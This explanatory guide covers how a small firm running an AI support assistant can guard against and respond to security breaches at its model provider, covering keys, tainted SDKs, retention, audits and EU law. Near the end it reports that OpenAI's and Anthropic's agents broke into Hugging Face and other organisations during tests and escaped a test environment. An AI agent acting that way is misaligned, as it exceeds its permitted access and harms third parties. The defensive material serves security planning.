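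The other tools need limits too. The look-up tool should return only orders from the shopper in the current conversation, so that a corrupted model can't collect every shopper's address. Larkdesk shouldn't give the model a tool that can open any web address it chooses, because the model could use it to send data out. A person should always carry out rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's account.

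Text for shoppers is harder to check. Ordinary code can remove links to any site other than the shop's own, which would stop a tampered model from sending shoppers to a fake payment page. Code can't check whether a sentence about the returns policy is true. Larkdesk could use fixed text for the most important policies and have someone read a sample of the other answers each week.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording which calls a model's software normally makes and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. Larkdesk could usefully set an alert for when refunds in an hour exceed three times the usual number. This would catch a sudden burst of fraud, but not a thief who takes one refund a day.

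### Sending less data, and having the provider keep it for less time

An intruder at the provider can steal only what Larkdesk has sent. To decide on a refund, the model needs the price and the delivery status, but not the shopper's address or phone number. If Larkdesk's code sends the whole order record, it sends these too, and a small change to the code would leave them out.

Names and addresses inside the tickets take more effort to remove. Larkdesk can run a program on its own systems that replaces them with labels such as "CUSTOMER_1" before sending the text, then puts the real names back into the answer. The program will miss some details, because shoppers misspell things and describe their lives in unpredictable ways, but the archive would still be much less useful to a thief. Larkdesk should also delete old tickets that it uploaded for tests or fine-tuning as soon as the work is done,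 since the intruders at Fireworks took this kind of data.

How long the provider keeps ordinary requests matters as well. Suppose Larkdesk sends v tickets a day, the provider keeps them for R days, and an intruder who can read both stored and live data stays undetected for d days. The number of exposed tickets is then roughly:

v × (R + d)

Suppose a firm sends its model provider 500 tickets a day and an intruder goes undetected for five days, as happened at WorkOS. If the provider keeps tickets for 30 days, the breach exposes 17,500 of them, counting both those already stored and those that arrive during the five days. With zero retention, where the provider analyses each request and then discards it, the breach exposes only the 2,500 that arrive during those days, and an intruder who reached only the archive would get none.

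Providers have a reason to keep the data, however. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that people who misuse models for serious cyberattacks can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. A system that checks each request alone and then deletes it can miss the pattern. Anthropic adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to notice without records of normal traffic. Zero retention could therefore protect Larkdesk's tickets if the provider is breached, but make it harder to catch someone using Larkdesk's stolen key.

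For this reason, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, even for customers who previously had zero retention. According to Anthropic's support page, the policy took effect on 9 June 2026 and left the terms for its less capable models unchanged. A firm with a zero-retention agreement could keep it by using one of those models, which would probably be capable enough to answer questions about kettles.

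Many customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled to accept the new rule. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 of them. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then send any warning to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the records. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company charges for storage and data transfers. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* mentions that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

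The arrangement keeps the archive off Anthropic's servers, so someone who broke into Anthropic's storage would not find Larkdesk's tickets. But Anthropic's systems still need permission to read the records, and an intruder who controlled those systems might be able to use it. The attacker who read Uber's data with Fireworks' credentials used this kind of permission. Larkdesk would have to restrict that permission and monitor how Anthropic used it.

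Small firms may not get the option. Anthropic was introducing it in phases to eligible customers, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access. Customers also have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A bank has people for that, but Larkdesk would have to add it to the work of engineers who finish at six. Larkdesk will probably do better to remove personal details before sending anything, which works with every provider and needs nobody's permission.

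### Which measure helps with which route

None of these precautions keeps the assistant running if the provider goes offline. That would require a second model from another company. Two of the precautions can make another problem worse.

| Measure | Data at the provider | Keys and accounts | Installed software | Model's answers | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period and lock file | No effect | Fewer chances for malware to steal keys | Strong against short attacks, weak against patient ones | No effect | No effect |
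| Secrets kept apart, approved addresses only | No effect | Malware finds fewer keys | Limits what malware can read and send | No effect | No effect |
| Spending limit | No effect | Caps the bill | No effect | No effect | A thief can use up the limit and stop the product |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | Strong once the thief loses access to the program | Little effect while malware is running | No effect | No effect |
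| Passkeys, fewer connected accounts | Protects files that a stolen login would open | Strong against fake login pages | No effect on attachments | No effect | No effect |
| Checks and limits on refunds | No effect | No effect on stolen API keys | Limits refunds that malware requests | Caps the loss, whatever the cause | No effect |
| Less data, shorter retention | Strong | Zero retention can make a stolen key harder to notice | No effect | No effect | No effect |

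## What should a builder do once a provider reports a breach?

In an invented incident, Larkdesk's provider emails its customers at 18:40 on a Friday to say that an attacker has taken over an employee's account and that some customers' API keys may be exposed. Most of Larkdesk's staff have gone home, and one engineer is on call. The timing is realistic, since OpenCode's intruder also got in on a Friday night.

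### Friday, 18:40: checking the notice

The engineer follows Larkdesk's rule for security notices and looks for this one on the provider's own site. Mistral AI's *Security advisories* page, for example, makes this easy by giving each incident a reference number and a date that customers can compare with an email. Poireault reports that after the OpenCode breach, the security firm Safeguard suggested searching one's inbox for the warning's exact subject line. This search finds the message but doesn't show that it is real, because criminals can copy a subject line once it is public.

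If the provider's site has no notice yet, the builder can still start by replacing her key through that site. This is safe even if the email is fake, and she loses an hour if the alarm is false. She also checks the usage page, because signs of trouble can appear before the notice does. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenCode 遭攻击* that some OpenCode users got usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before they heard from OpenCode.

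Then she lowers the limit on automatic refunds from $50 to zero, because nobody knows yet whether the intruder could affect the model's answers. A person now has to review every refund. Larkdesk pays about 50 refunds a day, so at three minutes each the reviews take two and a half hours a day.

### 18:55: finding every key, library and app

Larkdesk keeps a list of everything it gets from the provider: API keys and what uses them, SDK versions, desktop apps, coding assistants, connected accounts and uploaded files. Searching the source code would not replace this list, because keys may also be stored elsewhere. Safeguard's advice to OpenCode users mentions keys in build pipelines, settings files, coding agents and colleagues' computers, and warns that other administrators may have added keys.

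The list has five keys, but the provider's website shows six. The usage records show that the sixth is used every Monday morning, which reminds the engineer of a weekly sales report that a former colleague set up. She could make that connection only because each program has its own key. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* advises against sharing personal keys, partly because sharing makes usage harder to trace.

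### 19:10: replacing the keys

Official advice differs on what to do first. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* tells customers to revoke a suspect key immediately. OpenRouter's *API Key Rotation*, which covers routine replacement, describes how to avoid downtime by creating a new key, moving every program to it, and then deleting the old one. Safeguard recommended the same order after the OpenCode breach.

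The right order depends on what the key does. Larkdesk can revoke its test keys at once, because no shop will notice. Revoking the live key first would stop the assistant, but keeping it active for another 20 minutes would give a thief more time to use it. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites Unit 42's finding that criminals feed stolen keys into resale services within minutes. At the rate the Mexican company's bill grew, 20 minutes of misuse would cost about $570. That may be a fair price for keeping the shops running. But if the key also opens stored files, or somebody is already misusing it, the engineer should revoke it first and accept the outage.

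For the live key she does the following:

1. She creates a new key with the same permissions and spending limit, and tests it.
2. She puts it in the server's secret store and restarts the program, which would otherwise keep using the old key from memory.
3. She watches the old key's usage for a few minutes. Any request that still arrives comes from a program she forgot or from a thief.
4. She revokes the old key on the provider's site.
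5. She sends a request with the old key and checks that the provider refuses it.

A key works as long as the provider has it on a list of valid keys. Deleting it from a settings file doesn't revoke it, just as deleting it from OpenCode's Console didn't. The wording can be confusing, because the button that revokes a key on Anthropic's site is labelled "Delete API Key". The test in step 5 shows whether a key has been revoked.

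The provider may also block a key before the builder replaces it. Anthropic and Google blocked keys that they thought the OpenCode breach had exposed, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026). A builder still using one of those keys could have lost service without warning, which is another reason to be able to install a new key quickly.

Passwords need to be replaced as well as keys. OpenAI warns that turning on a second login step does not end existing sessions, so customers should reset the password first. Logging out of all devices on OpenAI can take up to 30 minutes. The engineer also looks for keys and users that nobody at Larkdesk created, because an intruder with a login could have added them. If the provider has not yet shut out its own intruder, the new keys may leak too, and she will have to replace them again after the provider does so.

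### 20:00: searching the logs

A large bill is easy to spot, but a careful thief may not cause one. Auth0, a login company, points out that thieves often use stolen keys in ways that look like normal use, and advises firms to record their normal usage beforehand. Larkdesk can do better by comparing two counts for each key:

unexplained requests = requests the provider billed − requests Larkdesk's own programs logged

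A thief who imitates normal traffic still adds to the provider's usage count but not to the count in the builder's own logs. Failed requests and retries can also cause small differences, so the engineer checks whether the gap is larger than on an ordinary day.

On Thursday, Larkdesk's programs sent 120 requests with one of the test keys, but the provider billed for 162. The 42 extra requests cost less than a dollar, so a spending alert would not have gone off. The engineer asks the provider's support team which internet addresses the extra requests came from and what those requests did.

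She also checks what the model did. A thief can't pay refunds with a stolen API key, but an intruder who altered the model's answers could cause wrong refunds, so she compares the week's refunds with the delivery records. She starts from the earliest date the intruder could have been in the provider's systems, not the date of the email.

Even if she had found nothing, Larkdesk would still have needed to revoke the old keys, as Safeguard also advises.

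### Saturday, 09:00: rebuilding a laptop

In the morning the provider adds that the attacker published a tainted version of its SDK, available for three hours on Wednesday night. Larkdesk's seven-day wait kept it off the live servers. But the on-call engineer had overridden the wait on her laptop to try a new feature, and she created all of Friday's new keys on that laptop.

Advisories usually list signs of infection. For its tainted SDK, Mistral told customers to look for a particular file in the temporary folder, a process running from it, a marker in the system's settings and connections to one IP address. These signs can confirm an infection, but their absence proves little, because malware can delete its own files. Larkdesk should therefore treat any computer that ran the tainted version as infected if the malware could infect that type of computer.

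Removing the library would not be enough, because the thief who took METR's key also added their own login credential to the server so they could come back. METR stopped the server, copied its disk, and replaced every credential on the server. It then copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Copies like these let investigators look for evidence after the original is gone.

Larkdesk does much the same. It disconnects the laptop, copies the disk and checks the advisory for warnings about the cleanup, because the TanStack malware could delete a victim's files when they revoked a token. A colleague then uses a clean computer to replace every secret the laptop could reach, including Friday's new keys. The engineer wipes the laptop, reinstalls its software, and checks stored container images and downloads for the tainted version.

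### 12:00: whether to keep using the model

By noon Larkdesk has to decide how far it still trusts the provider.

| What the provider reports | What Larkdesk does |
|---|---|
| The intruder had no way to reach the models or the systems around them | Keeps the model, and restores automatic refunds after its own tests pass |
| It doesn't know yet | Keeps the model for answers, and has a person approve every refund |
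| The intruder changed the model, a filter or the router | Stops using the model and switches to another provider |
| It has gone offline or suspended Larkdesk's account | Switches, or passes tickets to people |

The provider doesn't know yet, so Larkdesk keeps handling refunds manually. It reruns 200 old tickets with known outcomes, and all pass, so at least a crude change to the model is unlikely. Switching providers now would not bring back any stolen data, and it would replace a model Larkdesk knows well with one it knows less well.

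Restoring a service needs as much care as shutting it down. In May 2026, METR turned off nearly all its public services after someone warned it that hackers were targeting it. A few days later, it restored one of them without noticing a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. Luckily, the attackers did not try that service again. Larkdesk should write down its conditions for restoring refunds while it still has reason to be cautious.

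### Keeping a second model ready

A gateway can translate Larkdesk's requests into another provider's format, but it can't make the other model behave the same way. Larkdesk's engineers have adjusted its instructions over many months to suit one model. If the instructions say to refund orders that are "clearly lost", that model may check the delivery status first, while another may issue the refund based only on the shopper's claim. The models may also use tools differently. The second model may leave out the order number, call two tools at once or call the refund tool again when the first response is slow.

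Tests don't transfer fully either. A test that expects a particular sentence will fail a model that says the same thing differently. Larkdesk should write most of its tests to check only the outcome, such as whether it paid the right refund, because those tests work with any model. It also needs new tests for the mistakes that only the second model makes.

The cheapest way to keep a second model ready is to run the 200 old tickets through it every week. Suppose each ticket needs three requests, each sending 1,500 tokens and receiving 200, at $3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received. Each run costs about $4, so weekly runs cost about $215 a year. The engineers' time costs far more, because they need perhaps a week or two to adapt the instructions and a few hours a month to keep up with changes. A few live tickets a day would be a better test than old ones, but a second company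 would also hold shoppers' data.

Larkdesk also has to arrange the legal terms for a switch in advance. Under EU law, a firm that handles personal data for its customers needs their permission before it passes the data to another company. If Larkdesk's contracts with the shops name only one model provider, it would have to get the shops' permission before it could switch to another on a Saturday afternoon.

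People may be the better fallback for a short interruption. A day's 500 tickets take about 33 hours at four minutes each, so the shops and Larkdesk's staff could share the work for a day but not for a month.

### When both providers fail together

Long interruptions can happen without an attack. On 10 June 2025, errors disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for more than ten hours. A second provider helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. On 18 November 2025, for example, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people.

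Suppose two providers are each unavailable a and b of the time, and their failures are unrelated. Larkdesk reaches both through one shared part, such as a gateway, which is unavailable s of the time. The share of time without any model is then roughly:

s + a × b

If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, Larkdesk would lose about 44 hours of service a year with either one alone. With two providers that share no components, it would lose about 13 minutes. But if it reaches both through the gateway, and the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, the total rises to about nine hours, and adding a third provider would hardly reduce it. These percentages are illustrative, but any realistic figures would give a similar pattern. Larkdesk should therefore be able to reach its second provider without the gateway.

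Shared parts matter even more in a breach, because one compromised part can expose keys for several providers. OpenCode's Console held keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a customer who used all three had to replace all three sets of keys at once. The October malware in LiteLLM took every provider's keys from the gateway's database. Buying the same model through two clouds protects against an outage in one cloud, but a fault in the model or the software around it can affect both, as Anthropic's misrouted requests did in 2025.

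### 14:00: telling the shops and the authorities

At 13:00 the provider's support team replies that the 42 requests came from a hosting company where Larkdesk has no servers, and that one of them downloaded a file of 3,000 old tickets. Larkdesk had uploaded the file in spring to test a new prompt and never deleted it. Whoever stole the key now also has shoppers' data, so Larkdesk has legal deadlines to meet.

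Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shops are controllers of their shoppers' data, Larkdesk is their processor, and the model provider works for Larkdesk.

A controller must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the board of Europe's data-protection authorities, define "aware" as reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, a controller may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start, but it must begin the investigation promptly. If the breach happened at a processor, the controller normally counts as aware once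 the processor has told it.

Larkdesk has to tell the shops "without undue delay". The law gives processors no fixed number of hours, but the EDPB says they should not delay the notice to assess the risk, because that is the controller's job. If Larkdesk writes to the shops at 14:00 on Saturday, their 72 hours end at 14:00 on Tuesday. If Larkdesk waited until it understood everything, it would repeat Mixpanel's mistake of leaving its customers without the details for weeks.

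Larkdesk is the controller for some data, such as its own employees' details or its contacts at the shops. If the provider's email on Friday had confirmed that such data was stolen, Larkdesk's own 72 hours would have run from 18:40 on Friday to 18:40 on Monday. It should assume that the weekend counts. Being small doesn't exempt it, and failure to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

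The notice to the authority has to include:

- what happened, with the approximate number of people and records
- a contact for questions
- the likely consequences
- what the firm has done or plans to do about them

Estimates are acceptable, and details can follow. The shops must also tell the shoppers if the breach puts them at high risk. A ticket about a late parcel poses little risk, but some of the 3,000 tickets may contain a medical reason for an order or a pasted password, so somebody has to read or search them.

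These rules may become looser. EU governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that they want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches firms must report, but that no obligation has changed yet. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position.

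California gives firms more time. Since 1 January 2026, a company must notify affected residents within 30 calendar days. If the breach happened at a company that doesn't own the data, that company must tell the owner, and the owner's 30 days start then, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025). The law allows delays for police investigations and for establishing how far the breach went. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the firm must also send the state's Attorney General a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law covers only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a government ID number, or an email address together with its password, so a support ticket about a kettle will often fall outside it.

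Larkdesk's message to the shops should contain no links or attachments, because criminals may send imitations. Larkdesk should also post the same facts on the page where shops log in, so that they can check the message the way the engineer checked the provider's email.

### Records that have to exist beforehand

Larkdesk could answer most of the weekend's questions only because it had kept the right records.

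| Record | What it is for | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| List of keys, SDKs, apps, connected accounts and uploaded files | Finding what to replace | Always current, with old versions for a year |
| Each request's time, key, size and tool calls, without the text | Finding unexplained requests | At least a year |
| Software versions installed on each machine and in each image | Finding tainted software | At least a year, or as long as the image exists |
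| Internet addresses that servers and laptops contacted | Finding stolen data on its way out | A year if affordable, otherwise 90 days |
| Refunds, with who or what approved them | Finding wrong actions by the model | At least a year |
| Text of tickets and answers | Finding a hidden trigger, and working out whose data a thief took | About 30 days |
| Old tickets with known correct results, without names | Testing the model or its replacement | As long as the product exists |
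| Contacts at each shop, and what its contract requires | Sending notices | Always current |

These retention periods are a judgement based on past cases. The names of companies affected by the March attack on LiteLLM came out five months later, so a firm that deleted its records after 90 days could no longer have checked what happened. Even a year would have been too short for the theft from OpenAI's forum, which became public more than a year afterwards. The smaller records need little storage. Larkdesk makes about 1,500 requests a day, so at one kilobyte each, a year's log takes up about half a gigabyte.

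Ticket texts are different because they are what a thief wants. Keeping them for only 30 days leaves less to steal, though Larkdesk may be unable to investigate an older incident fully. Larkdesk should keep all these records in a separate account where its engineers' normal logins can add entries but not delete them, so that an intruder with one of those logins can't erase the evidence. It should also keep a copy of the shops' contact details somewhere it can reach when its own systems are down.

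## What can a builder find out about a provider's security, and what does the law require?

Larkdesk could act that weekend only because its provider wrote to it. The contract and the law determine whether a provider has to notify a builder, and how soon. A builder has the most influence before it signs up, while it can still choose another provider, so that is the time to look at a provider's security.

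### What providers publish

Most large providers have a trust page with their audit certificates, security policies and a list of suppliers that handle customers' data. The list is quick to read but incomplete. European law requires a provider to tell customers before it passes their personal data to a new supplier, but only for data it processes on their behalf. The provider can choose suppliers for its own records, such as who logs in to its website, without asking customers. An analytics firm like Mixpanel may therefore hold the names of Larkdesk's engineers without being on the list.

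A provider's bug bounty rules show which systems outsiders may test. OpenAI's rules excluded the forum through which Hacktron's researchers got in. The exclusion gave honest researchers little reason to look there, though it didn't prove the forum was weak. A long list of security advisories can also mislead, because the provider may simply be more open about its problems than others are. OpenAI, for example, kept quiet about the theft from its internal forum for more than a year.

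The most specific statements about security appear in documents about catastrophic risk, which few customers read. Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of it, highlights an error involving the outside workers Anthropic hires through vendors to give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, their traffic ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

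The error did not affect builders' own requests, but it is good evidence that a wrong setting on a safety filter can go unnoticed for most of a year, even at a company that employs people to look for such errors.

### What an auditor checks

Builders often ask for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and technical measures it uses to protect data. The company describes its system and controls, and the accountant tests them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on one day, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

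The auditor tests many controls by sampling. Suppose a provider promises to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, and 400 people left during the year. The auditor picks 25 of them and checks the dates. If the provider forgot four of the 400, the chance that the sample misses all four is:

(375/400) × (374/399) × (373/398) × (372/397) ≈ 77%

The provider would probably pass a security check, but an intruder needs only one forgotten account. The attacker who got into LiteLLM in October used a single key that nobody had revoked.

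ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that a company has a process for finding risks, giving someone responsibility for them and reviewing the results. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI.

These audits are good at finding carelessness, which causes many breaches. They are weak evidence that a company could keep out a determined state attacker, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own rules. Spies who use an unknown flaw or recruit an engineer may not cause any control failure that an auditor would see. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to "broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 and both ISO standards, and had added its own measures to protect its models.

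Larkdesk can usually get the full SOC 2 report by signing a confidentiality agreement. It should check four things:

- whether the report covers the API, or only another product
- when the period ended
- which failures the auditor found
- which suppliers the auditor left out

Larkdesk should also check whether the SOC 2 report covers "processing integrity", the criterion for whether a system's output is complete and accurate. This criterion is the closest match for Larkdesk's worry about altered answers, but it is optional, so a company can have a clean report without it.

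### RAND's five levels

A certificate doesn't show which attackers a company could keep out. The usual scale for that comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) examines what it would take to stop different attackers from stealing a model's weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates which attackers could use each one and defines five security levels.

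| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Each level includes the ones below it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the idea to research know-how, such as the "algorithmic secrets" that were reportedly in the OpenAI repository Hacktron reached. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories. A thief can sometimes get it from a short conversation.

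No leading provider claims it can stop every state attacker. Anthropic's protections for its strongest models aim to stop most criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. They do not aim to stop states that can combine previously unknown flaws, or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who can get access to systems that process the weights. This seems close to SL3 without protection against the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic said in its August report that no leading developer currently meets the higher bar.

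According to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy, the standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. That month, it also released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the standard.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale more directly. According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the requirement for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded groups that don't work for a state. Google set this standard itself, and the analysis criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

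OpenAI lists its security measures instead of stating a security level. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the stricter rules OpenAI had imposed on work with such models, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the weights. A customer can't tell from this list which attackers OpenAI expects the measures to stop.

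Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for all developers whose models could do the work of whole research teams. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if one company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the most careless developers would set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves customers with no date by which any provider will reach SL4.

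### Why protecting the weights doesn't protect Larkdesk

RAND's levels measure protection against theft of model weights. If a spy copied Claude's weights, Larkdesk's assistant would keep answering tickets as before. The theft would endanger the public, because whoever has the weights can remove most of the model's safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). A builder worries instead about attackers altering answers, tainting software or stealing tickets, none of which requires copying the weights.

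Anthropic's February report lists ten security controls, and the first protects the model's weights better than it protects a builder's data. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, because its weights take up several terabytes and a slow transfer gives staff time to notice. If the limit were 100 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours to copy. The 17,500 tickets that a 30-day archive could expose, at two kilobytes each, would take about three seconds. The limit wouldn't affect a malicious change to the model's hidden instructions, which goes into the system rather than out of it and may be only a few hundred bytes long.

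Other controls on the list protect customers too. Anthropic requires hardware keys for logins, a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a second employee's approval for access to weights and other sensitive resources. It also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, which could have stopped malware like the TanStack worm. But the August review notes that Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and didn't say which six. That makes sense as a defence against attackers, but it means customers can't tell which controls have gaps.

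Providers' security aims are starting to broaden. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says its security work aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By January 2027, it wants to keep complete central records of its important AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of tampering by employees, intruders or the models themselves. It also says it can't guarantee how effective its security will be against future attackers.

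Larkdesk would learn more by asking the provider a few direct questions than from a RAND level. Can one employee change the hidden instructions or the filters without a second person's approval? Does the system that publishes the SDK hold a long-lived password? How would the provider know if the weights on one of its servers differed from the approved ones? A small customer may not get an answer, but larger customers ask such questions too, and the provider may have published its replies to them.

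### Terms worth asking for

A contract can't make a provider more secure overnight, but it can settle who has to do what after a breach.

**Notice within a fixed time.** The GDPR doesn't set a number of hours for a provider to notify its customers of a breach, so Larkdesk should ask for notice within 48 hours. It should also ask for a second deadline for the details, so that it doesn't have to wait for them as OpenAI did after the Mixpanel theft.

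**Notice of new suppliers.** Thirty days' notice would give Larkdesk time to object, or to remove its data before a new supplier gets access to it.

**Retention.** The contract should state how long the provider keeps prompts, uploaded files and backups, and when it deletes them after the customer leaves.

**Logs.** Larkdesk found its thief by asking which internet addresses had used its key. It should have a right to receive this information by a set deadline, covering at least the past year.

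**Liability.** This decides who pays, and it is where standard terms favour the provider most.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 were alike on the main points. Both companies promised not to train on business customers' data by default, and both listed their suppliers and let customers object to them. They offered their services largely "as is" and, with some exceptions, capped their liability at the customer's fees over the previous twelve months.

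For Larkdesk, that cap would be only roughly $3,800, because it pays the provider about $10 a day at the ticket numbers and prices assumed earlier. Larkdesk's own exposure is much larger, because under the GDPR a firm that passes its customers' data to a supplier remains fully liable to those customers if the supplier fails in its duties. The shops could therefore claim their whole loss from Larkdesk, which might recover only $3,800 from the provider. Larkdesk should put a cap in its own contracts with the shops and buy insurance that explicitly covers breaches at its suppliers. Neither would stop shoppers from claiming compensation under the GDPR.

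### When the customer is small

A firm that spends $3,800 a year can't negotiate with OpenAI. It accepts the terms on a web page, and if it proposes changes, it will probably get no reply. This may be fair, since a provider with a huge number of customers can't run different procedures for each, and many small firms pay less than an hour of a lawyer's time would cost.

Small customers sometimes benefit from the demands of large ones, though they may not get some options, such as Anthropic's option of keeping records in the customer's own cloud. Larkdesk can still compare several providers' standard terms and choose a provider with a shorter retention period or a firmer promise of notice.

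Buying through a large cloud company can help more. Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If Larkdesk already rents its servers from one of these companies, it can use the same contract, login system and logs for the model, and it has one company to call if something goes wrong on a Saturday. The cloud company is also used to inspections by banks and governments.

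Cloud services have limits as well. The model's developer may set separate terms for its model. The cloud company may cap its liability in the same way, and it can't check the weights for a backdoor any better than the developer can. Larkdesk should also find out which company runs the model and stores the prompts, since this differs between services.

### The EU's rules on AI models

The EU's AI Act sets separate security rules for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that leading models easily exceed. Since August 2025, these providers have had to protect both the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

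The Act doesn't define adequate protection. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have all signed. Under the code, a provider names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, which must include both insiders and non-state outsiders, and describes measures that match this goal. METR (2025) gives encryption of unreleased weights as one such measure in an example framework for developers. A provider that signed the code also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights.

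That report goes to the Commission, not to builders. The Act requires providers to give builders documentation of a model's abilities, its limits and how to integrate it, but doesn't require them to tell Larkdesk about a break-in. Larkdesk has to rely on the GDPR, which applies only if the intruder reached personal data. If an intruder changed the model's answers without reading anything, Larkdesk might have no right to be told unless its contract included one.

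The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover. It first used these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face and three other organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October it had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

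Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

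The outcome matters to builders even though neither case began with an attack on a provider. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test environment, the Act will do little to regulate the environment where OpenAI's agents first escaped. Any fine would go to the public budget, though, not to any firm that lost data.

### Rules for software and for banks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software, so it applies to the apps and libraries that providers publish. Since 11 September 2026, a product's maker has had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to both a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users.

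An incident can count as severe under the law if it could have put malicious code into a product, even if it didn't. Malware ran in OpenAI's app-signing system in March 2026, and the company told the public ten days later. If this happened today, the authorities would probably expect a warning within a day. It is less clear whether the law covers free SDKs, because it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. It probably covers a provider's SDK, which exists to sell the provider's API. It mostly doesn't cover a hosted model that builders reach only through an API.

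Financial firms in the EU have stricter rules. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to put certain terms in every contract with them, such as help during an incident. If a supplier supports an important function, the firm also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

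Suppose a bank wanted to offer Larkdesk's assistant to its customers. The bank would ask for inspection rights and fast notice of security incidents, and it would ask about the model provider too. Larkdesk can't pass on rights it doesn't have, so it might lose the sale because of the provider's online terms, which it accepted years earlier.

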